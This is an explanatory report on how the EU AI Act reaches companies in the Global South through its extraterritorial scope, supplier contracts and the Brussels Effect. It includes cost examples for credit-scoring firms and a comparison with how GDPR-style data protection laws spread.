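# How Exposure to EU Markets Shapes AI Rules in the Global South

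## What does the EU AI Act require, and whom outside Europe does it reach?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states agreed on the text in December 2023 and signed it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Parliament and the governments amended it in July 2026, before its heaviest duties had begun to apply. The Act regulates AI according to how dangerous the use is. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on those who build systems for a longer list of uses, and places no duties on most AI.

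The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly, without national legislation, and it binds some companies that have no office in Europe. Lawmakers in the Global South have also borrowed from it, to very different degrees. "Global South" is a loose label for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia. It hides how unequal they are by grouping Brazil and India, which have huge home markets and their own software industries, with countries whose economies are smaller than a mid-sized European city's.

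### The Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" in a 2012 article and expanded it into a book in 2020. The term refers to the EU's power to shape rules and conduct abroad through the size of its market, without treaties or threats. Companies meet European rules because they want European customers, and some then find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere.

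Bradford does not expect this to happen with every European rule. Five conditions have to hold:

1. Market size. The market must be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The EU has about 450 million consumers, most of them well off by world standards.
2. Regulatory capacity. The regulator needs the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
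3. Strict rules. A company that meets the toughest standard usually meets the laxer ones as well, so only the toughest standard travels.
4. Targets that cannot move away. An investor can shift capital to another country to escape a rule. A company cannot shift Europe's consumers out of Europe.
5. Products that are costly to split by market. If a company can cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everybody else, it will, and the European rule stays in Europe.

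AI easily meets the conditions of market size and customers who can't move elsewhere. Whether companies make separate versions for different markets depends on the product. Training a large language model costs so much that its maker has good reason to train one for the whole world. A credit-scoring model learns from a particular country's repayment records, so a lender may well need a separate model for each market, and then nothing pushes the lender to apply the European standard elsewhere. The EU's regulatory capacity looked strong until it missed its own deadlines for the AI Act.

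Bradford distinguishes two versions of the Brussels Effect. In the de facto version, companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no local law requires it. In the de jure version, governments outside the EU write EU-style rules into their own law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied both ideas to a draft of the AI Act. It tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the law, and that the de facto effect was most likely among large US technology companies with high-risk systems. For the de jure effect, it argued that the Act would be the first and most influential attempt to turn "trustworthy AI" into something developers can carry out. Both conclusions are forecasts, and the firmer one is about large US companies, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a scoring start-up in Lagos.

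Either effect is easily confused with the Act's legal reach. A Kenyan company that meets the Act's requirements for its German clients is obeying a law that applies to it. The de facto effect begins only when the company also meets those requirements for its Kenyan clients.

### What the law demands

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This covers machine learning and, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, older systems that reason from rules and facts written by human experts. The Commission sorts these systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, transparency and minimal. The Act imposes no obligations for minimal-risk systems, which the Commission estimated, when it drafted the law, would make up 85% of all systems.

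The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine prohibited practices in the Act's top risk tier, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ninth, which the 2026 amendment added and which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Besides "nudification" apps, it covers general image generators sold in Europe if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with them and the provider has no reasonable safeguards in place.

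The transparency duties are light by comparison. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, providers of generative AI must make its output detectable as AI-made, and those who publish deepfakes must label them.

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, as with medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas and includes recruitment, exam scoring, border control and credit scoring. A provider that judges its Annex III system to pose no significant risk can treat it as outside the high-risk class, but it must document that assessment and register the system.

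The Act splits duties between two parties. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. The deployer uses it professionally. Providers carry most of the load. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must:

- run a continuous process to find, document and reduce the system's risks;
- train, validate and test the system on relevant, representative, good-quality data;
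- draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance;
- build the system so that it records logs automatically, and keep those logs for at least six months;
- give deployers instructions for use;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack.

The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* summarises the first four of these, which are Articles 9 to 12. Article 16 adds administrative duties. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 16*, the provider must also have a quality management system, sign an EU declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark, register the system in an EU database, and correct faults after the sale.

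Before that paperwork counts, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Makers of credit-scoring or recruitment systems assess their own. Outside assessors matter more for AI inside regulated products, where existing product law determines whether one is required.

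Technical standards should make self-assessment easier. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard that the EU has published, the Act presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement, so a company can follow a checklist instead of interpreting the statute. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. This delay is probably the worst part of the present situation for a small company far from Brussels, because interpreting the statute takes lawyers and following a checklist mostly doesn't.

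During the negotiations, Parliament and the governments added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models can be used for many tasks and include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their makers have had to provide documentation since August 2025. EU-OSHA (2024) lists annexes covering two separate sets of documentation, one describing the model itself and one for companies that build products on it. The second set matters a good deal outside the rich countries. A start-up in Bogotá that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is the provider of that tool and has all the duties above if it sells the tool in Europe. It can hardly write an honest technical file about a model it knows nothing about. The annexes also set criteria for identifying models with "systemic risk".

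Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the ceilings for fines:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million | 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €15 million | 3% |

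The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. The 2026 amendment extended most of that relief to somewhat larger firms. A scoring company with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000 for neglecting its high-risk duties. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, its sales in Nigeria or Ghana count towards that limit.

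### Who is covered outside the EU

Under Article 2, the AI Act covers every provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there, wherever the provider is. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the current text. Placing a system on the market means making it available there for the first time as part of doing business, paid or unpaid. The Act therefore covers a Nairobi company that supplies an AI system to even a single client in Vienna.

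The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if the system itself is outside the EU.

A company in Lagos might build a model that predicts whether a person will repay a loan, and a lender in Lisbon might want its scores for applicants in Portugal. The Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk because a score can decide whether somebody gets money, housing, electricity or a phone line, according to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The entry in Annex III makes an exception for fraud detection, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. It also covers only natural persons, so a model that scores only companies falls outside it.

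If the Lagos company licenses its software to the lender, or lets the lender query it online, it has clearly supplied a system for use on the EU market. The company is then a provider, responsible for everything from risk management to the CE mark, and the lender is the deployer.

Now suppose the lender sends the applicants' files to Lagos, where the company runs them through the model on its own servers and sends back a number. The lender never touches the software, and nobody has placed anything on the EU market. The European Commission's *Recital 22* describes almost exactly this case, in which an EU operator contracts work out to an operator abroad, who processes data from the EU and returns the result. Without the output clause, the lender could avoid the Act by having the Lagos company run the model.

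The Lagos company is therefore covered, and because it uses the system under its own authority, it is a deployer. The heavier duties, however, fall on providers, and a provider must have placed a system on the market or put it into service. The first means the Union market, and the second, when a company puts a system into service for its own use, means use "in the Union". Under a literal reading, a company that runs its own model in Lagos has done neither and owes only a deployer's lighter duties. That reading would deprive the clause of most of its effect. Article 2 names providers abroad as well as deployers, and Recital 22 gives the prevention of circumvention as the purpose, so a court would probably interpret the definition broadly enough to include the company. No one can test this on a credit score before December 2027, when the duties start.

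The Act is also unclear about whether use in the EU must be intended. Article 2 uses the phrase "is used in the Union", while the recital uses "intended to be used in the Union". If the Lagos company scores customers for a Nigerian bank, and the bank's parent company in Paris starts basing its own decisions on those scores without telling anyone, the Lagos company is covered under the article's wording but not under the recital's. Articles are binding and recitals only guide their interpretation, but that may still leave the company unsure whether the Act applies to it.

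The Act exempts military and national security uses, systems that exist only for scientific research, and private non-professional use, regardless of location. It also exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, so it would still cover the Lagos company's scoring model if it were released under a free licence.

The Act's protection depends on a transaction's connection to the EU. If the Lagos company scores Nigerians for a Nigerian bank that uses the scores only in Nigeria, the Act does not apply. It also does not apply if a European company builds the scoring software and sells it only in Nigeria, because the Act covers systems sold in the EU. A rejected applicant in Lisbon can complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of the decision, but the Act gives neither right to an applicant in Lagos, even if the same model rejected them both.

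Enforcement outside the EU is weaker than the text of Article 2 might suggest. National market surveillance authorities police most high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and certain systems built on them. The inspection powers that the EU set out for the AI Office in 2026 let officials enter business premises "located in the Union", so they do not cover premises in Lagos. An authority can act much more easily against the lender in Lisbon, so the Act's requirements are likely to reach Lagos as a clause in the lender's contract.

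### The calendar after the 2026 amendment

The Act applies in stages, and the Digital Omnibus moved the stage that matters most. Under the original Article 113 the duties for Annex III uses would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. Some papers from 2026 still give those dates. They are wrong now. The amended Article 113 and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* agree on the following:

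| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; general provisions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; marking of AI-made content by generators on the market before August 2026 |
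| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Annex III systems thus gained sixteen months and product-based systems twelve. The official reason is that the standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Both are failures of Europe's own regulatory capacity, which is on Bradford's list. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and the delay doesn't fix that. The criticism is fair for the core duties, since the seven listed above mostly survive, but there are some real cuts elsewhere. AI in machinery, for example, moves from the Act's main regime to the EU's machinery law, which is to take over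 equivalent requirements by August 2028.

The delay helps some companies more than the table suggests, because the Act largely spares systems that are already on the market. A high-risk system that a provider lawfully sold in the EU before the relevant date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If even one unit went on sale in November 2027, the provider could keep selling the same type and model afterwards with no extra certification. A foreign provider with a finished product therefore has a reason to find its first European customer before December 2027 and then leave the design alone. It is much less clear that the Lagos company could use this exemption if its model has only ever run in Lagos, because the exemption covers systems that have been placed on the market or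 put into service, and the company has done neither.

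## How do companies in the Global South respond to EU requirements?

A company in the Global South can face AI Act demands even when the Act does not apply to it, because European customers pass their own duties on to suppliers. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, examine how this works for banks, financial technology companies (fintechs) and other technology firms in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They distinguish four forms of exposure:

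1. Direct legal application. The company falls under the Act itself, like the Lagos company that scores loan applicants for a lender in Lisbon.
2. Contract terms. A European customer or parent company writes AI requirements into an agreement, such as a right to audit the supplier or a duty to report incidents.
3. Evidence as a condition of business. The customer wants proof, such as test results or a description of the training data, and buys elsewhere if it gets none.
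4. Supervisory or reputational pressure. Regulators, investors or a parent company's risk managers start asking about a company's AI, although nobody is sure that the Act covers it.

A company can negotiate a contract term or decide that a customer isn't worth the paperwork, but it can't negotiate the requirements of the EU AI Act. Okoro and Radeljić point out that a contract can divide tasks and liability but can't change anyone's legal role. If the facts make a Lagos company the provider, a clause naming a Lisbon lender as provider won't protect the company from a European authority.

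Contracts can also impose requirements on firms that have no role of their own under the Act. A Nairobi firm that labels images for a German provider of high-risk AI usually has no such role. But Article 25 requires the provider and certain of its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. The Nairobi firm may then have to document where its data came from, report changes in its methods and give auditors access.

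### What the four-country study can show

Okoro and Radeljić used published documents to examine four business scenarios in all four countries. In the first, a fintech supplies a European bank. In the second, an African bank buys a system from a European vendor. In the third, an African firm does data labelling, testing or technical support in a European supply chain. In the fourth, a multinational runs one system across its European and African subsidiaries. For each scenario, they asked what role the company has under the Act, how the system connects to the EU, what the system is for, and who holds the documents that would prove compliance.

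The Act imposes the same duties in every country, so a credit-scoring provider has the same obligations in Johannesburg as in Cairo. Countries differ in how much existing regulation a company can reuse. South African banks already have rules on governance and outsourcing. Nigeria has a 2023 data protection law and central bank rules for payment companies, but a company has to connect the two itself. Kenya regulates digital lenders, and Egypt has a large outsourcing industry that is used to foreign contracts. These rules and experience help a company map its data or review a vendor, but they don't settle whether the company is a provider or a deployer, or whether anyone uses its output in the EU.

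Their more useful finding is about who holds the evidence. A bank with excellent governance may be unable to inspect a model it bought, and a fintech with detailed test results may not have analyzed its legal role. Okoro and Radeljić are right to present these only as possibilities, because they interviewed no one and saw no confidential contracts or internal records. They also conclude that contractual exposure may be broader than direct legal exposure. This is plausible, but they infer it from how the law allocates duties and did not count contracts.

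Their timeline is also out of date. They treat the high-risk duties as applying from 2 August 2026 and urge companies to act quickly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing those duties was in force by 29 July 2026. The delay doesn't undermine the scenarios, which depend on roles and contracts, but it gives a credit-scoring company in Lagos well over a year longer than that timeline suggests, unless its customer wants the file early.

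### One version, two versions or none

When a company must meet the Act for its European customers, whether its customers at home also benefit depends on two decisions described in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. The company first decides whether selling in Europe is still worthwhile. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU-compliant version everywhere or keep a separate version for other markets. Only selling the compliant version everywhere produces a de facto effect. The report focuses on multinationals, but its reasoning applies equally well to a Nigerian firm with a few clients in Portugal.

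Selling one version is the better choice when

R₁ − V > R₂ − L − D

R₁ is what the company earns outside the EU with the compliant version, and V is the running cost of extending EU safeguards to those customers. R₂ is what it earns there with the ordinary version, L is the cost of making that version meet local law, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. The fixed cost of EU compliance, such as writing the technical file, appears on neither side because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe.

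In this invented example, a credit-scoring company has 5,000 users in the EU and 40,000 at home. Its EU business earns a margin of €100,000 a year before compliance costs. Complying with the Act costs €30,000 a year plus an amount for each user who gets the safeguards. Maintaining a separate home version costs €25,000. Home law has no such requirements, and home customers pay the same for either version. The table shows how much the EU business adds to the company's yearly profit after all these costs.

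| | €0.25 per user | €2 per user | €0.25 per user, EU margin only €40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version for everybody | €58,750 | −€20,000 | −€1,250 |
| Separate EU and home versions | €43,750 | €35,000 | −€16,250 |
| Leave the EU | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Best choice | One version | Two versions | Leave |

If the safeguards cost €0.25 per user, extending them to the company's 40,000 home users costs €10,000. A second version would cost €25,000, so the company extends the safeguards even though no local law requires them. At €2 per user, extending them would cost €80,000, so the company keeps two versions. With a smaller EU margin, the EU business would still make €8,750 on its own, but that is less than the cost of either option. The company therefore leaves the EU, and its home users keep the old product.

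The size of the EU margin affects only whether the company stays in the EU market. Once it has decided to stay, the choice between one version and two depends on costs at home. With these numbers, the company switches to two versions if the safeguards cost more than 62.5 cents per user, or if they still cost 25 cents but the company grows beyond 100,000 home users. EU exposure is therefore less likely to protect people in large countries. A company that depends heavily on Europe has a strong reason to protect Europeans, but if it also has millions of customers in Brazil or India, it has a strong reason to build them a separate version without the safeguards. Other things being equal, customers of a small exporter in a small country are most likely to get European safeguards for free.

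The example assumes that home customers don't care which version they get, which is optimistic. If the compliant version asks loan applicants for more documents, 2% of the home users might give up. If each of those 800 people was worth €20 a year, the company would lose €16,000 in business on top of the €9,800 it spends on safeguards, and selling two versions would again be the better choice. Home customers might also prefer the compliant version. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* notes that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE mark as a sign of quality. If a bank in Accra does the same and pays more for a certified product, selling one version becomes more attractive.

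A company can also adopt only some of the safeguards outside the EU. How many it adopts depends partly on when in development the EU and non-EU versions have to split, which Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. A requirement that changes the data or the training forces an early split, so the company has to build two systems, while one that changes only the interface allows a late split that costs little. For example, when European rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla restricted Autopilot in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

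This suggests that a credit-scoring company would apply only some EU requirements at home. Automatic logs cost little per user and the company has already written the code, so it might as well keep them running everywhere. But if human oversight means that a trained person reviews doubtful rejections, the company needs more reviewers as the number of applicants grows, and it can leave that step out at home. An applicant in Lagos might therefore be rejected without anyone reviewing the decision, even though the system logged it.

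The Act sometimes pushes companies towards separate versions of a system, because the training data for a high-risk system must take account of where people will use it. A credit-scoring company that needs a model for each market can reuse only its working methods. Laws at home can have the same effect. Siegmann and Anderljung list India and Indonesia among the countries that require companies to store or process some data locally, which makes it harder to run one system for every market.

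This applies only to companies that sell to Europe. Customers of a lender that has never had a European client gain nothing this way.

### What compliance costs

The fixed cost in the example is close to a real estimate. In late 2020, the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners studied what AI rules would cost companies, on behalf of the Commission. According to a summary by DataGuidance, a legal information service, they estimated about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. The estimate covers training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

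CEPS itself later warned, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), against applying the 17% to every company. The figure holds only for companies that do not already meet any of the requirements, and most at least test their product's accuracy. The Commission's own estimate, repeated in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied the proposal to amend the Act, is much lower, at most about €10,000 for a provider of high-risk AI that follows standard business procedures. Verification, which some systems would need, would add €3,000 to €7,500.

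The biggest disagreement is over the cost of the quality management system, the set of written procedures by which a provider controls design, testing and corrections. CEPS estimated that a company without one would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set it up, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then told small businesses to expect to pay up to €400,000. CEPS objected that the think tank had probably added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, but *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats the €400,000 figure.

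Commission staff left the quality management system out of their impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they argued that most companies making AI already had one and that including it would be "misleading". That is much less likely to be true of a four-year-old fintech in Lagos than of a medical device maker in Germany. A young company with no formal procedures could face costs close to €400,000 in the first year, although CEPS is right that this is not typical. In the invented example, yearly maintenance alone would raise fixed costs from €30,000 to €101,400. That is more than the EU margin of €100,000, so the company would leave Europe even without the set-up cost.

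The Act already let the smallest companies use a simplified quality management system, and in 2025 the Commission proposed extending this to all small and medium-sized companies. Lower wages also reduce the cost of compliance. The Commission's estimates use European labour costs, such as €40 an hour for registering a system, and an engineer in Nairobi costs much less. But European lawyers and outside assessors charge Kenyan clients the same as anyone else, and a small company can't spread the bill over many customers. The Commission acknowledged in the *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) that small providers of high-risk AI "would have to bear similar costs as large companies".

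All of these figures are forecasts. The Commission wrote in 2025 that there were "no reliable calculations" of what companies pay under the Act, since most of it did not yet apply. It relied instead on a multiple-choice survey in September 2025 of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary promise to meet some of the Act's requirements early. Of the 44 companies that answered, almost half had more than 750 employees. One in five expected compliance to cost at least 80% more without harmonised standards, and the Commission calculated an average increase of 34%. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), published by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, criticises the Commission's savings estimates as too simple and one-sided. The estimates are even less reliable for a supplier in Egypt, because companies that volunteered to comply early are a poor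 guide to those that first encounter the Act in a customer's questionnaire.

The Commission also asked a panel of small and medium-sized firms what they found hard about the Act. The most common answer, given by 30%, was uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied to them. Firms outside Europe face the same problem, and they also have to deal with the unsettled meaning of "used in the Union", so they probably spend a good part of their initial compliance money finding out whether they have to comply.

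### Certificates and supplier contracts

European buyers were asking foreign suppliers for proof of good procedures long before the AI Act. CBI, a Dutch government agency that helps exporters in developing countries sell to Europe, describes the practice in *What requirements must outsourcing services comply with for the European market?*, a guide from about the end of 2022. It separates legal requirements, such as data protection, from those that buyers treat as compulsory although no law imposes them. The main example of the second kind is an information security system, often certified under the international standard ISO 27001. Buyers are unlikely to consider a supplier without such a system, especially in finance or health care.

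This is an example, from a neighbouring field, of Okoro and Radeljić's third form of exposure, in which companies must provide evidence to do business. It also gives some support to the Commission's view that many companies have a quality management system, at least among established outsourcing firms. CBI reports that some buyers deal only with suppliers that have one, and that they prefer systems they recognise, such as ISO 9001, even to a good in-house system. A general quality certificate doesn't cover everything the AI Act requires, but a firm that holds one is better prepared than a start-up that has never written down its procedures.

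CBI says that a quality management system mainly shows that a supplier takes standards seriously and can repeat its processes, and that it doesn't guarantee good software. In separate advice to IT exporters, CBI suggests asking whether a certificate has marketing value and looking for help with the cost, for example through national IT associations in Kenya, Uganda or Ghana.

For AI, the obvious standard for companies to certify against is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk processes and continual improvement. A certificate shows a buyer that the company has a system for managing its AI, but it doesn't show that a particular credit model treats applicants fairly. It also doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised European standard. A certified company in Lagos would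 still have to do its conformity assessment, though much of the paperwork might be ready.

Others are already using the Act to promote the certificate. *AI Software Export Standards Guide 2026*, a post on the e-commerce company Alibaba's blog for sellers, recommends ISO/IEC 42001 to Southeast Asian software exporters. It cites an August 2026 deadline, after which any organisation selling AI in the EU would supposedly have to meet strict requirements. The deadline for high-risk systems has since moved, and most AI systems were never subject to such requirements. The post is marketing and isn't evidence that Southeast Asian companies are buying certificates, but it shows how a law that sets no requirements for a company's product could still lead the company to pay for a certificate it doesn't need.

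Contracts can cause the same kind of confusion. A bank in Lisbon that buys credit scores from a company in Lagos has to consider the AI Act, the European Banking Authority's outsourcing guidelines, which have applied since 2019, and EU rules on banks' digital resilience. The bank's questionnaire may mix all of these with its own preferences. Okoro and Radeljić advise suppliers to ask which demands come from law, and they ask customers not to demand "full AI Act compliance" from every supplier. This is sensible advice, but a ten-person company with one large European client has little power to insist on it. It will probably sign whatever it receives, even if that means promising things it may not be able to do.

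Documents can also pass from European vendors to companies in the Global South. An African bank that buys an AI system from a European vendor, for example, may receive the instructions, known limitations and monitoring requirements that the vendor wrote for its European customers. Okoro and Radeljić suggest that a bank that can't get this information should record what is missing, push for better contract terms or restrict its use of the system. If someone at the bank reads the information, it could help borrowers in Nairobi more than many certificates would.

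It is harder to tell how far this has changed companies' conduct. Okoro and Radeljić had no access to contracts, and CBI's guide predates the Act and contains no counts. Neither source shows how many suppliers have received AI questionnaires, how many lost business over them, or whether anyone improved a model as a result. The argument that contracts spread the Act's requirements rests on Article 25 and the precedent of information security, which are good reasons to expect the demands to arrive but not evidence of how suppliers respond.

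### Do multinationals protect users in poorer countries equally?

A large foreign company can affect more people in the Global South than any local exporter, so it matters whether it applies its European safeguards there. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a Brookings analysis of the draft Act, policy researcher Alex Engler expects this to depend on how the system is built. LinkedIn's job recommendation model draws on one worldwide network of users, which makes it hard to separate out Europe. If LinkedIn changes how it trains or documents the model for Europe, users in Bogotá will probably get the changed model too.

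By contrast, a company that builds hiring software for individual employers already makes separate models for different jobs and languages, so Engler thinks it would probably follow the Act only for the models used in Europe. It might keep automatic logs everywhere, since they are useful and cost little once they exist. It would have less reason to clean its data carefully, test thoroughly or pay for human oversight where nobody checks. This matches the calculation above for the credit-scoring company, and it suggests that a job applicant in Jakarta would be less protected than one in Europe.

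A de facto effect looks more likely for physical products. A manufacturer saves money by running one production line with one set of tests, so Engler expects many foreign manufacturers to adapt to the Act's rules. Siegmann and Anderljung also count medical devices among the products most likely to see this effect. A hospital in Kampala that imports a scanner with built-in AI may well get the European version without asking for it. Siegmann and Anderljung consider credit scoring an unlikely case, because lending markets are more regional.

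Public criticism can give multinationals a reason to avoid obvious double standards. Siegmann and Anderljung note that critics attacked Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries than elsewhere. They think AI companies are even more exposed to such criticism because journalists follow them closely and their own employees protest. Criticism is less effective against differences that outsiders can't see, such as how often a person reviews automated rejections.

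The same AI system can come with different protections in different countries. In Okoro and Radeljić's scenario, headquarters chooses the software and a subsidiary in Africa uses it, perhaps without seeing the technical file, the vendor contract or the record of changes. Suppose the group uses the software to rank job applicants. Once the high-risk duties apply, an office in Lisbon must assign oversight to people who know when to overrule the software and have the necessary training and authority. An office in Johannesburg has no such duty under the Act if its rankings are used only in South Africa.

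The forecasts by Engler and by Siegmann and Anderljung both concern the draft Act. Researchers can't check them against what companies do until the high-risk duties start, except for the predictions about chatbot notices. Engler expected most websites to tell visitors worldwide that they are talking to a chatbot, because a notice is too small a change to justify a separate European version. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, since a company can just as easily show the notice only to visitors with a European internet address. The duty to give this notice has applied since August 2026, so a researcher could test the predictions by opening the same companies' websites from Lisbon and from Lagos.

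## Why did European data protection law spread, and was market access the cause?

The AI Act's main duties haven't started, so nobody can yet observe how other countries respond to them. European data protection law has a much longer record. The EU passed a Data Protection Directive in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018. The GDPR also binds companies outside Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

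Under the GDPR, personal data can leave the EU freely only for a country with an adequacy decision, the European Commission's finding that the country protects personal data well enough. Companies elsewhere usually have to sign standard contract clauses or get approval for group-wide rules. A government can therefore hope to help its companies by passing a law similar to the EU's, but copying the AI Act brings no such benefit. If the hope of easier market access spread data protection law, lawmakers have less reason to copy the AI Act. A few governments wrote or revised their data protection laws with adequacy in mind, but many others seem to have copied EU law for reasons that had less to do with trade.

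### What the count of 172 countries shows

The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counts 172 countries that had passed a data privacy law by March 2025. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Since then, an average of 3.3 countries a year have passed one, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

The faster pace since 2020 is weak evidence of the GDPR's influence, because the long average includes decades when hardly any countries legislated. Greenleaf's earlier totals were 76 countries in 2011 and 132 in 2019, according to MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*. That is seven a year, faster than since 2020, and most of those years came before the GDPR applied. The totals don't fit together perfectly. At 5.4 a year, about 145 of the 172 countries must have had a law by the end of 2019,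 so he probably found some older laws later. Either way, the GDPR can't explain most of the list. If Europe was the model for the earlier laws, it was through the 1995 Directive.

Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted fewer countries than Greenleaf at about the same time, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Their title refers to laws in effect, while Greenleaf lists laws that parliaments have passed, which probably explains some of the gap.

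Greenleaf's count also treats a thorough law with a working regulator the same as a law that nobody applies, and it leaves out revisions of existing laws. This omission matters more every year. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) concludes for the first time that revisions are now more important than new laws.

Greenleaf judges whether a law is European by looking for provisions typical of EU law. In Thailand's act, for example, he pointed to the right to data portability (taking your data to another company) and the duty to report data breaches, according to *The European model* by CNIL, the French data protection authority. MLex's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* quotes his estimate that almost all of the laws that 42 countries had passed since 2017 were "strongly GDPR-influenced". He also told MLex that countries vary a great deal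 in which parts they copy.

Carrillo and Jackson (2022), in *Follow the Leader*, applied the same idea to 20 Latin American countries. They picked nine elements that the GDPR introduced or strengthened, including portability, breach notification, impact assessments for risky processing and heavier fines, and looked for them in new laws and bills. By the end of 2021, 12 of the 20 countries had a general data protection law. Brazil, Ecuador and Panama had passed their first such laws in 2016 or later, and Costa Rica, Mexico and Uruguay had updated theirs. Brazil copied nearly all nine elements, while Ecuador's legislators dropped the right to be forgotten from their final text and Panama ignored most of the list.

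This method detects similarities between laws but can't show what caused them. Carrillo and Jackson repeat Greenleaf's own warning that only a detailed study of a country's legal history can establish why it adopted a provision.

### Six routes from Europe into foreign law

According to *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023), Bradford gives three reasons why a government outside Europe might adopt a GDPR-like law: it may want data to flow freely to and from the EU, its international companies may already comply, or it may regard the GDPR as the gold standard. Schwartz (2019), in the *NYU Law Review*, objects that the EU negotiates with individual countries, applies the adequacy test flexibly and offers a legal model that others can easily adopt, rather than simply imposing its rules. Trade agreements, drafting help and an older treaty bring the number of routes by which Europe could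 change a foreign law to six, and each should leave different evidence.

| Route | How it would work | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decisions | A government rewrites its law to win or keep free data flows | Countries with the most EU data business move first, stay close to the EU text and set up an independent regulator |
| Trade agreements | The EU obtains data protection commitments in a trade deal | New rules follow the deal and match its clauses |
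| Exporters' lobbying | Companies that already follow EU rules want their rivals at home to carry the same costs | Exporters publicly support the bill |
| Drafting help | European officials or experts pay for or advise on the bill | Europeans appear in the drafting record, even where EU trade is small |
| Convention 108 | A country joins a European data protection treaty and aligns its law | Laws or amendments cluster around the date of joining |
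| Emulation | Lawmakers copy a text because it is prestigious or ready to hand | Adoption has little to do with EU trade, and neighbours copy one another |

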